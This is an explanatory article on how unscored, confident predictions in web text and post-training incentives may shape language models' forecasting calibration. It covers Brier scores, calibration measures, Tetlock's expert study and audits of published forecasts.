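# How Unscored, Confident Predictions in Web Text Affect Language Models' Forecasts

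## Predictions that can be scored and predictions that cannot

Large language models learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. People also use them to forecast, by asking for the probability of an election result, a product launch or a war. The training text is full of forecasts from newspaper columns, analysts' notes, company announcements and forum posts, and hardly anyone checks them against what happened. Models may pick up bad forecasting habits from this material. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training otherwise identical models on more and less punditry. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and interpreting it requires a few definitions.

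### Two ways of writing about one ceasefire

On 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. Two days later, the risk-intelligence company RANE wrote in *Amid India and Pakistan's Tenuous Ceasefire, Future Flare-Ups Remain Possible* (2025) that further clashes along the Line of Control in Kashmir "remain possible", at least until the two sides agreed on firmer measures. Until such an agreement, the prediction would be correct whether or not fighting resumed, since possible events often don't happen.

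By contrast, the RAND Forecasting Initiative set exact terms for its question on the same conflict, *Will hostilities between Pakistan and India result in at least 100 total uniformed casualties*. The casualties had to include at least one death and occur between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Injuries and deaths on both sides counted, but accidents did not. The organisers would rely on major news outlets, not government announcements alone, and they had a rule for a battle that ran past the deadline. The answer was No, so anyone who had answered Yes was wrong and could not argue otherwise.

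A question with such a precise threshold covers only part of what people worry about in a war. Sixty casualties in August would have been an escalation in any ordinary sense of the word, but the question would still have resolved No.

A *resolvable prediction* states an event, a deadline and a test, so that anyone can later check whether it came true. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why each part is needed. People can disagree about what "successful" means in "Company X has a successful first quarter", but whether the company made a net profit that quarter is a matter of record. Without a deadline, "AI reached human level capabilities" can never resolve as false, because it could still happen later.

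Vague predictions can sound confident. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) warned that without meaningful political dialogue, the risk of renewed hostilities "will remain". The wording is firm, but no period of peace, however long, would show that the risk had been absent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, described the same combination of confidence and vagueness in a master class published by Edge (2015). He said that pundits describe a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, but on close inspection give no conditions, time frame or likelihood for it.

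An *unscored prediction* is a published prediction that nobody checks against the outcome. Many can't be checked, but others would be easy to check, such as a columnist's prediction that a named company will be bankrupt by Christmas.

Vague predictions can be scored, though imperfectly, if readers first translate them into probabilities. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed using panels of readers to do this for pundits' phrases. The economist Larry Summers had written that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel read this as somewhere from 70% to 99% and settled on 85%, while superforecasters (people with some of the best accuracy records in forecasting tournaments) gave the same claim a 72% probability. A vague pundit's score can depend mostly on who translates the phrase. For example, readings of "distinct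 possibility" could range from 20% to 80%, and if the event happens, the scoring method described next gives the 20% reading a penalty sixteen times as large as the 80% reading.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance has allowed for its not happening, and the fault, if there is one, shows only over many forecasts. The usual measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ forecasts the *Brier score* is

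$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Certainty that proves right every time scores 0, certainty that proves wrong every time scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the figures in the 1950 paper are double the modern ones.)

The *log score* is the main alternative. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over forecasts, and lower is again better. In practice, the two scores differ mainly on extreme probabilities. A wrong forecast made with total certainty receives a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log score.

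Both are *proper scoring rules*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if no statement gives forecasters a lower expected penalty than the probability they really believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher expected penalty. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list the absolute difference between probability and outcome alongside the Brier and log scores. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming it is certain, so a tournament using the rule would reward overconfidence.

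Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90% and six come true. Each of the six hits adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the total and each of the four misses adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33. Although the forecaster favoured the right side more often than not, this is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge of the events.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among events given 90%, about nine in ten should occur. Here six did, so the calibration gap is 30 percentage points. Ten forecasts are few, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If the events are independent and the 90% is accurate, six or fewer would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Independence matters because related forecasts, such as ten about one ceasefire, could all fail together.

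Real forecasts come at many different probabilities, so researchers sort them into groups. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the common method for yes/no questions. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and, in each bin, take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts, to get the *expected calibration error* (ECE). In the worked example, every forecast falls into one bin and the ECE is 0.30.

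ECE has two weaknesses that matter for claims about language models. First, the number of bins can change the result, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. For example, a model might give five events a 52% chance and five others a 58% chance, and only the first five happen. With ten bins, all the forecasts share a bin, where the average forecast is 55% and 50% of the events happen, so the ECE is only 0.05. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.53. Second, ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Forecasting 90% for events that happen 60% of the time gives an ECE of 0.30, and so does forecasting 60% for events that happen 90% of the time. A high ECE alone is therefore not evidence of *overconfidence*, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify.

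### Calibrated and uninformative

Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. Brier noted that a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would do best to say 30% every time. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale, the constant forecast scores 0.21, while the real forecaster, who did distinguish between days, scored better, at about 0.10.

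An event's *base rate* is its frequency across a whole set of questions. The table compares the 90% forecaster with some others on the same ten questions, six of which resolve Yes.

| Forecasts on the ten questions | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 90% every time | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 60% every time (the base rate) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |
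| 80% on five (four happen), 40% on five (two happen) | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but only the last forecaster knows anything about the individual questions. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to separate calibration from this kind of knowledge, in which the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts sort likelier events from less likely ones), plus the uncertainty of the questions. Always saying 90% gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. The forecaster in the last row gets 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

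For this reason, a Brier score means little on its own. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, reports a skill score relative to always forecasting the base rate. The usual formula is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base-rate Brier score. For the 90% forecaster, this is 1 − 0.33/0.24, or about −0.38. A negative score means the forecasts were worse than always forecasting the base rate.

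Some language models beat the base-rate forecast and others do not. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the constant base-rate forecast scored about 0.216. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 0.234. The models saw only the question and could not search for news, and newer models have since appeared, so these scores are little evidence of what a current forecasting system can do. They do show how much the choice of baseline matters, since the Qwen model appears modestly skilled when compared with a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores 0.25, but not when compared with the base rate.

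### How a language model comes to have habits

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given the first half of a newspaper column, it will produce a plausible second half in the tone such columns usually have. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Developers show it examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people prefer, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The pretraining text stops at a date called the knowledge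 cutoff. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that researchers can therefore question a model about events that happened after that date and score its forecasts immediately, provided it has no access to later news.

Web predictions enter a language model's training mainly through pretraining. But a finished assistant's habits may come from either pretraining or later training, so an overconfident tone doesn't by itself show that web text is the cause.

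### Three suspected effects

Overconfidence is the most obvious effect to expect. If writers state forecasts flatly and seldom publish corrections, a model that imitates them may assign a 90% probability to events that happen 60% of the time.

*Optimism* means giving good outcomes too high a probability and bad ones too low. Company announcements and product plans are a likely source, since companies rarely predict in them that their own projects will fail. Optimism is easy to confuse with overconfidence, because either could lead a model to give 90% to good outcomes that happen 60% of the time. The two have different effects on forecasts of unlikely good outcomes. If such outcomes happen 10% of the time, an overconfident model might give them 2% and an optimistic one 25%.

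Even then, a bias in one direction may not reflect optimism or pessimism. The 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated were biased towards rain. In four of the five probability groups, it rained less often than even the lowest forecast in the group implied, and it rained on half of the occasions given a chance of 80% or more. Pratt and colleagues found the opposite bias in PaLM 2, an older Google model, which tended to treat most events as unlikely. Such a model would seem optimistic when asked whether war will break out and pessimistic when asked whether a treaty will be signed, so a test for optimism needs questions about both good and bad events.

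The remaining possible cause is *uninformative hedging*, which means weakening a claim with words such as "could" or "may" so that no outcome would count against it. Pratt and colleagues give the example of a pundit who says that a politician "could get elected" and can claim to have been right whoever wins. A model that learned this style would make forecasts that no outcome could show to be wrong.

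Web text contains plenty of both overconfidence and hedging, so one model might show both, and the two errors could cancel out in an average. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of ten events, six of which happen, and 60% to each of ten others, nine of which happen. Its average forecast is 75%, which matches the share of events that happened, so the errors appear only when each group is checked separately. Hedging in prose is even harder to detect, because a test that requires a number excludes words like "could". Detecting it requires reading what the model writes when nobody has asked for a probability.

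## How accurate published predictions have been

A model that imitates good forecasters should forecast well, so the accuracy of people who publish predictions matters. Most of the evidence comes from one long study by Tetlock, who scored experts' answers to a private survey. The study tested the kind of people who write forecasts but didn't score the forecasts they published, so it is only indirect evidence of how accurate published forecasts are.

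### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces Tetlock's study of expert forecasts to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

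The typical question had three possible outcomes. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70% probability. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock scored each expert on calibration and discrimination.

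Accounts of the study differ on its size. The WNYC Studios radio interview *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000 predictions. Tetlock's own figures are much lower. The essay *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives "some 28,000", and the paper *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives "about 29,000". The larger number probably counts every rating separately. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the exact figure as 82,361 "probability estimates", which at three per question makes about 27,450 predictions. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and the fit is imperfect because 82,361 doesn't divide evenly by three and 29,000 is still a little high.

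Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules, including a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each of the three outcomes a 33% chance and an extrapolation rule that predicts recent trends will continue. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the extrapolation rule, while formal statistical models beat all the experts.

Random guessing, the "chimp" in Tetlock's study, was harder to beat than it sounds, partly because of how the questions were designed. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* recounts the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were difficult and the fixed answers ruled out foolish forecasts. Nobody could predict growth of a million per cent, for example, so ignorance did little harm to the chimp's score. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World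 Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the popular claim that the study showed experts to be no better than chimps. They say that specialists struggled to outdo experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also scored a small set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move.

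University students, who represented the uninformed public, did far worse than the experts. Forum posts and comment threads contain many amateur forecasts, so predictions on the web as a whole may be less accurate than the experts' predictions were.

### Too much change, in both directions

In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists did this more than people forecasting outside their field. Tetlock describes the extreme cases in *The problem with punditry*. "Boomsters" gave an average of about 65% to optimistic ten-year scenarios, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and 15% of these came true. "Doomsters" gave 70% to pessimistic ones, such as the break-up of Canada, and 12% came true.

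If every forecast had been at exactly those probabilities, the boomsters' Brier score would have been 0.38 and the doomsters' 0.44. Someone who knew only the base rates would have scored 0.13 and 0.11 on the same questions. These groups were the worst in the study, so their results shouldn't be taken as typical of pundits. But the scores complicate the idea that web text would make a model optimistic, because a model that absorbed both groups' habits equally might favour neither good news nor bad and still expect far too many dramatic events. Pratt and colleagues found the opposite tendency in PaLM 2, which treated most events as unlikely.

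Style of thinking distinguished the better experts from the worse ones, while politics and qualifications made little difference. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many sources and doubted grand theories "foxes". Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and that they did much worse than random guessing. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rule. They also said "maybe" and "however" a lot, so hedged language can accompany good judgment. Their hedges were informative because the survey also made them give numbers.

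Hedgehogs held such different big ideas that their mistakes partly cancelled out. According to Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging a large collection of bad forecasts can therefore produce a fairly good one.

### Why prominent forecasters are overconfident

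Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts whom the media sought out were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. The relationship was moderate. In his own book, Tetlock reports that a more balanced style of argument went with less overconfidence (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect) and less media attention (0.28).

One explanation is that media outlets select guests who make dramatic predictions. Tetlock asks the reader to imagine an executive choosing between a guest who expects more of the same and one who warns that radicals will seize power and send oil prices soaring. The executive has an obvious reason to book the second guest, even if neither guest changes what they say.

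The other explanation is that nobody scores pundits' predictions, so pundits have no reason to be careful. Even a failed prediction that everyone notices may have few consequences for the pundit. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), the book's first chapter, Tetlock lists what supporters of the Iraq war said when no weapons of mass destruction turned up. Some said the weapons would still be found, others that they had gone to Syria, and others that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. Hedgehogs relied on such defences most. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount that probability theory prescribed and foxes by 59%, according to LeCompte.

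Tetlock's study offers some support for selection. To get wary professionals to take part, Tetlock promised them anonymity, and the study named no winners or losers. The prominent experts were overconfident even without an audience to impress, so their boldness can't have been only a performance, though it could have been a habit they picked up on camera. The study can't test the effect of keeping score, because nobody in it faced a public penalty for being wrong.

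The best evidence on whether scoring makes forecasters less overconfident comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The tournament ranked teams by their Brier scores. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, showed very little overconfidence, about as much as weather forecasters do. They suggest that the prospect of a bad score was the reason. That may be right, but the project also recruited good forecasters, trained some of them to avoid common biases and put some in teams. A cleaner test would publish the scores of randomly chosen pundits and compare their overconfidence with that of other pundits.

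If published predictions are inaccurate mainly because confident people are over-represented on the web, text by less famous writers would be better to train on. If the main cause is that predictions go unscored, less famous writers would be careless too, and better training text would have to come from places that check predictions.

### Audits of what people actually published

Recent audits grade public statements instead of survey answers. In November 2025, a software developer used AI models to transcribe, extract and grade predictions from the *All-In* podcast, on which four technology investors discuss business and politics. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip overall, although one improved from 40% right in 2020 to 68% in 2025.

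The developer had two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the "right" and "wrong" verdicts. Two graders who each marked a random half of the predictions right would agree about 50% of the time, so 89% is good agreement. The verdicts could still be wrong, since both models could misread a vague remark in the same way. Grok was harsher when the two disagreed, so a host's score depends somewhat on the grader. Some predictions got no verdict. For example, the system marked a prediction of lasting inflation of around 3% as inconclusive because it might take a decade to check.

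The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the authors grade them a year later. From 2018 to 2025 they made 69 predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. That middle category leaves some room for generous grading. The authors counted two of the ten predictions from 2025 as hits and five as partly right, so that year's score is 20%, or 45% with half credit.

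The authors gave no probabilities, so their hit rate of 48% (33 hits, counting partial results as misses) is almost no evidence of how good their judgment was. If they were 90% sure of every prediction, they were badly overconfident, and their Brier score would be 0.43. If they thought each one had an even chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25. If they thought each one had a 20% chance, they were too cautious and would score 0.33.

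The hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. This is a fair defence, but readers can't tell how much credit the predictions deserve without an estimate of how unlikely each event was. The difficulty varied. One prediction, which missed, required a major retailer to make over 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents and advertising spending on such agents to reach $5 billion. Another, which the report's authors graded as a hit, was that a major AI lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. Fully grading that prediction requires judging the lab's motives as well as its actions.

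Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction of events but set too early a date. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022, so the prediction would now look prescient if it had carried no deadline.

Predictions with longer deadlines can stay unsettled for years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, by 2027. After two years, the only one settled was the prediction that open-source models would fade, which was clearly wrong. Of the other seven, three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade.

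### Forecasts of AI progress

The confident forecasters discussed so far have mostly done poorly, and the main exception is in forecasts about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies, whom critics often accuse of hype, came closest but were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

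| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
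| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1.

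Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents to the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

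The AI forecasts are weaker evidence in favor of confident pundits than their number suggests, because most depended on how fast AI would improve and so weren't independent. Company leaders may also have had better information about their own unreleased models, and they would have had a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not it was coming. Todd's explanation of the errors also fits Tetlock's results quite well. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so extending it would have been more accurate, much as the extrapolation rule beat Tetlock's average expert.

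Still, a confident tone doesn't reliably show that a particular claim is wrong. A model that had learned to discount every bold statement about AI would have underestimated AI progress, as the superforecasters did.

### How much of the web is prediction?

These studies cover a few hundred experts, one podcast and some forecasts about AI. Language models train on far more text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nobody appears to have published a count of the predictions in Common Crawl or any similar collection. How many of them are resolvable, and how many appear near a later report of the outcome, is also unknown.

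Searching for the word "will" would not be enough to count the predictions in web text, because the word also appears in shop opening hours, contracts and novels. The podcast audit suggests a workable method, in which a model extracts predictions from a random sample of pages and people check some of its choices. The sample would also need to include ordinary news reports, because they record the outcomes of many predicted events, even when they weren't written to correct a pundit.

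## How predicting text could teach habits of forecasting

We can work out what a given mix of text would teach a model even without a count of the web's predictions. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it came true. If enough writers tend to predict the future in the same way, the model should learn to do so too.

### Matching the text

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its *cross-entropy*, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

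$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The formula is the log score again, applied to text instead of events. Because the log score is proper, the model does best by giving each continuation its frequency in the corpus. The formula doesn't include the events that the text describes, so an outcome affects training only if some text reports it.

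Suppose companies ship a certain kind of product on time in 40% of cases, while 70% of articles written beforehand say flatly that the product will be on time and the rest say that it will be late. If the model gives probability $q$ to the "on time" wording, its average penalty is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The penalty there is 0.61, compared with 0.79 at the correct figure of 40%. Training on these articles alone would therefore push a model that started at 40% away from the truth. As a forecast of what happens, 70% has a Brier score of 0.33, and the base rate would have scored 0.24.

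The model in this example is optimistic, but it is much less certain than the articles it learned from, because their writers disagree. Each article it writes will sound sure, but about 30 in every 100 will say that the product will be late. If the writers instead agree about each product, expecting 70 particular products to be on time and the other 30 to be late, a model that can tell the products apart will learn probabilities near 100% and 0%. If the consensus is unrelated to the outcomes, the Brier score rises to 0.54. Imitation therefore produces extreme overconfidence most easily where commentators copy one another.

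Errors that writers share may also be harder to unlearn than scattered ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were shorter. (A false rule of a different design did lose some ground, so consistency doesn't always protect an error.)

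By analogy, training might filter out some of the pundits' individual mistakes but keep a habit they share, such as expecting too much change. The analogy is loose because a model can learn enough arithmetic to favour the right answer, but an article about an unreleased product may contain nothing that shows when it will ship.

### Calibrated to the text or to the world

Base models are often well calibrated when they answer factual questions, which seems to count against the imitation argument. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of many questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. It could reduce its cross-entropy by slightly lowering that probability in such cases. They argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided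 that the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it gives them.

The explanation applies to questions that resemble the training data, and an answer is "right" in this sense if it matches the one in the text. For trivia, the text usually has the correct answer, so a model calibrated to the text is also roughly calibrated to the truth. With articles about the future, a model can be calibrated to the text but not to the truth. In the product example, a forecast of 70% is perfectly calibrated to the articles but 30 percentage points too high compared with how the products turned out.

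*Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was overconfident on 5,000 prediction-market questions. In the comments, a reader called Sune distinguished two ways of getting a forecast from a model. The first is to have it continue a story many times and count how often the event happens, which should give calibrated forecasts if the endings in the training text are unbiased. The second is to ask for a number. The number is also text, so imitation would make it accurate only if the people who wrote such numbers were accurate, which Sune thought very unlikely.

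### What outcome reports add

The main reply to the imitation argument is that the web also contains reports of what happened. Estimating whether a product launched helps a model predict the wording of a launch-day report, so pretraining includes some practice at forecasting events whose outcomes appear in the text. A capable model could learn both that commentators say "on time" in 70% of cases and that products are on time in 40%.

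The model's output then depends on which kind of text the prompt resembles. If the prompt leaves this unclear, and the model gives probability $w$ to the text being an advance article, it writes "on time" with probability $0.7w + 0.4(1-w)$.

| Text that the prompt resembles | Probability of "on time" |
|---|---|
| Advance article | 70% |
| Later report, if the press reports every outcome | 40% |
| Either, equally likely | 55% |
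| Either, with the advance article four times as likely | 64% |
| Later report, if the press covers 90% of on-time launches and 30% of late ones | 67% |

The last row shows a weakness in the reply. Companies publicise launches, while many missed dates get little attention, so the available reports could mislead a model almost as much as the predictions did. News coverage in general is also uneven. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that plane crashes get far more coverage than motorcycle crashes, which may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this over-reporting of unusual events is one reason models struggle to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

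Larger models may be able to correct for some of this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggested that very large models could overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. But a banana's usual colour is easier to infer from text than the number of launches that nobody wrote about.

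A model also has to combine many separate reports into a base rate. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that this is possible in a simple case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained further on individual flips of imaginary coins, without being told how biased any coin was. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Even so, models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that bias a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. These probabilities were enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. However, the models' absolute accuracy was poor. Every flip was also labelled with the name of its coin, whereas news reports aren't labelled with the category of event they describe.

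Outcome reports also can't directly answer a real forecasting question. If a product's launch date falls after the knowledge cutoff, the corpus may hold dozens of articles predicting an on-time launch, but it can't hold the result. The model has to weigh those articles against what happened to similar products in the past.

### Choosing the kind of text

Prompts can steer a model toward one kind of text, at least when training makes the differences between kinds easy to learn. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text for most of pretraining. On a test of common sense, the resulting model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Addresses chosen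 to suit each test barely helped a model pretrained without them, raising its average over ten tests from 55.7% to 55.8%.

This suggests forecasting with a prompt that looks like a report written after the event. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tried this on a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. When asked to write a scene in which someone announces the 2022 Academy Awards, GPT-4 named the correct best actor in every attempt and the correct best actress in 42%, but it failed on best picture. When asked directly, it often did worse than random guessing.

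The trick worked poorly in a later test. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave newer models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with relevant news. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 when it was asked directly to 0.199 when it was asked to write a conversation between two famous forecasters, set on the day the question resolved. Most of the other models also did worse with the script. A scripted conversation between famous people may resemble fiction or punditry more than a news report. Both experiments used models that had been through post-training, so neither shows clearly what pretraining taught.

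Asking for a probability may be a more reliable way to avoid the style of opinion columns. Columnists seldom write "37%", while betting sites, forecasting platforms and weather services publish such numbers constantly. A request for a number therefore calls for the kind of text written by people who often lose money or reputation when they are wrong. This may answer Sune's puzzle, since the people who write probabilities could be much better calibrated than people in general. It is only a plausible guess, because no one seems to have tallied the sources of numerical probabilities in training text. If it is right, a model could write a glowing article about a product and then, when asked, give it a 40% chance of shipping on time.

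### The rival explanation: post-training

Assistants may instead have learned to be overconfident after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so developers who train for high scores will encourage guessing. Like an improper scoring rule, this marking would also reward overconfident forecasts.

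Human preferences could have a similar effect. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the people who compare answers during post-training often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. The essay has no new data on this, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research on reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training by predicting human preferences. These programs often gave higher scores to high-confidence answers, whether or not they were correct.

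Post-training could also make a model agreeable. In the comments on dynomight's post, the writer gwern observed that GPT-4's forecasts in a Metaculus tournament clustered around 60%, as if tuning had taught it to agree mildly with whatever outcome it was asked about. Asking the question both ways would help to distinguish agreeableness from imitation. In the product example, a model that imitates optimistic articles gives 70% to "on time" and 30% to "late", while an agreeable model might give 60% to each.

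Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn a bias from web text and post-training could then strengthen it. To find out how much each contributes, researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results.

### Four tests

If web text causes the bias, models should have it before post-training, whereas under the rival explanation base models should be mostly free of it. Testing this requires questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, because good calibration on trivia can't settle it. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, found that the base version of one small, older model, OLMo-7B, forecast much worse than its post-trained version, but a base model can also do badly because it handles questions poorly.

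**The bias should be stronger in prose than in numerical answers.** To test this, a researcher could give a base model the opening of an article, generate a hundred continuations and count how many predict success, then ask the same model for the probability of success. In the product example, about 70 continuations would predict success, while the model's stated probability would be near 40%. Using an assistant would make the gap harder to interpret, because training that rewards confident writing could also produce it.

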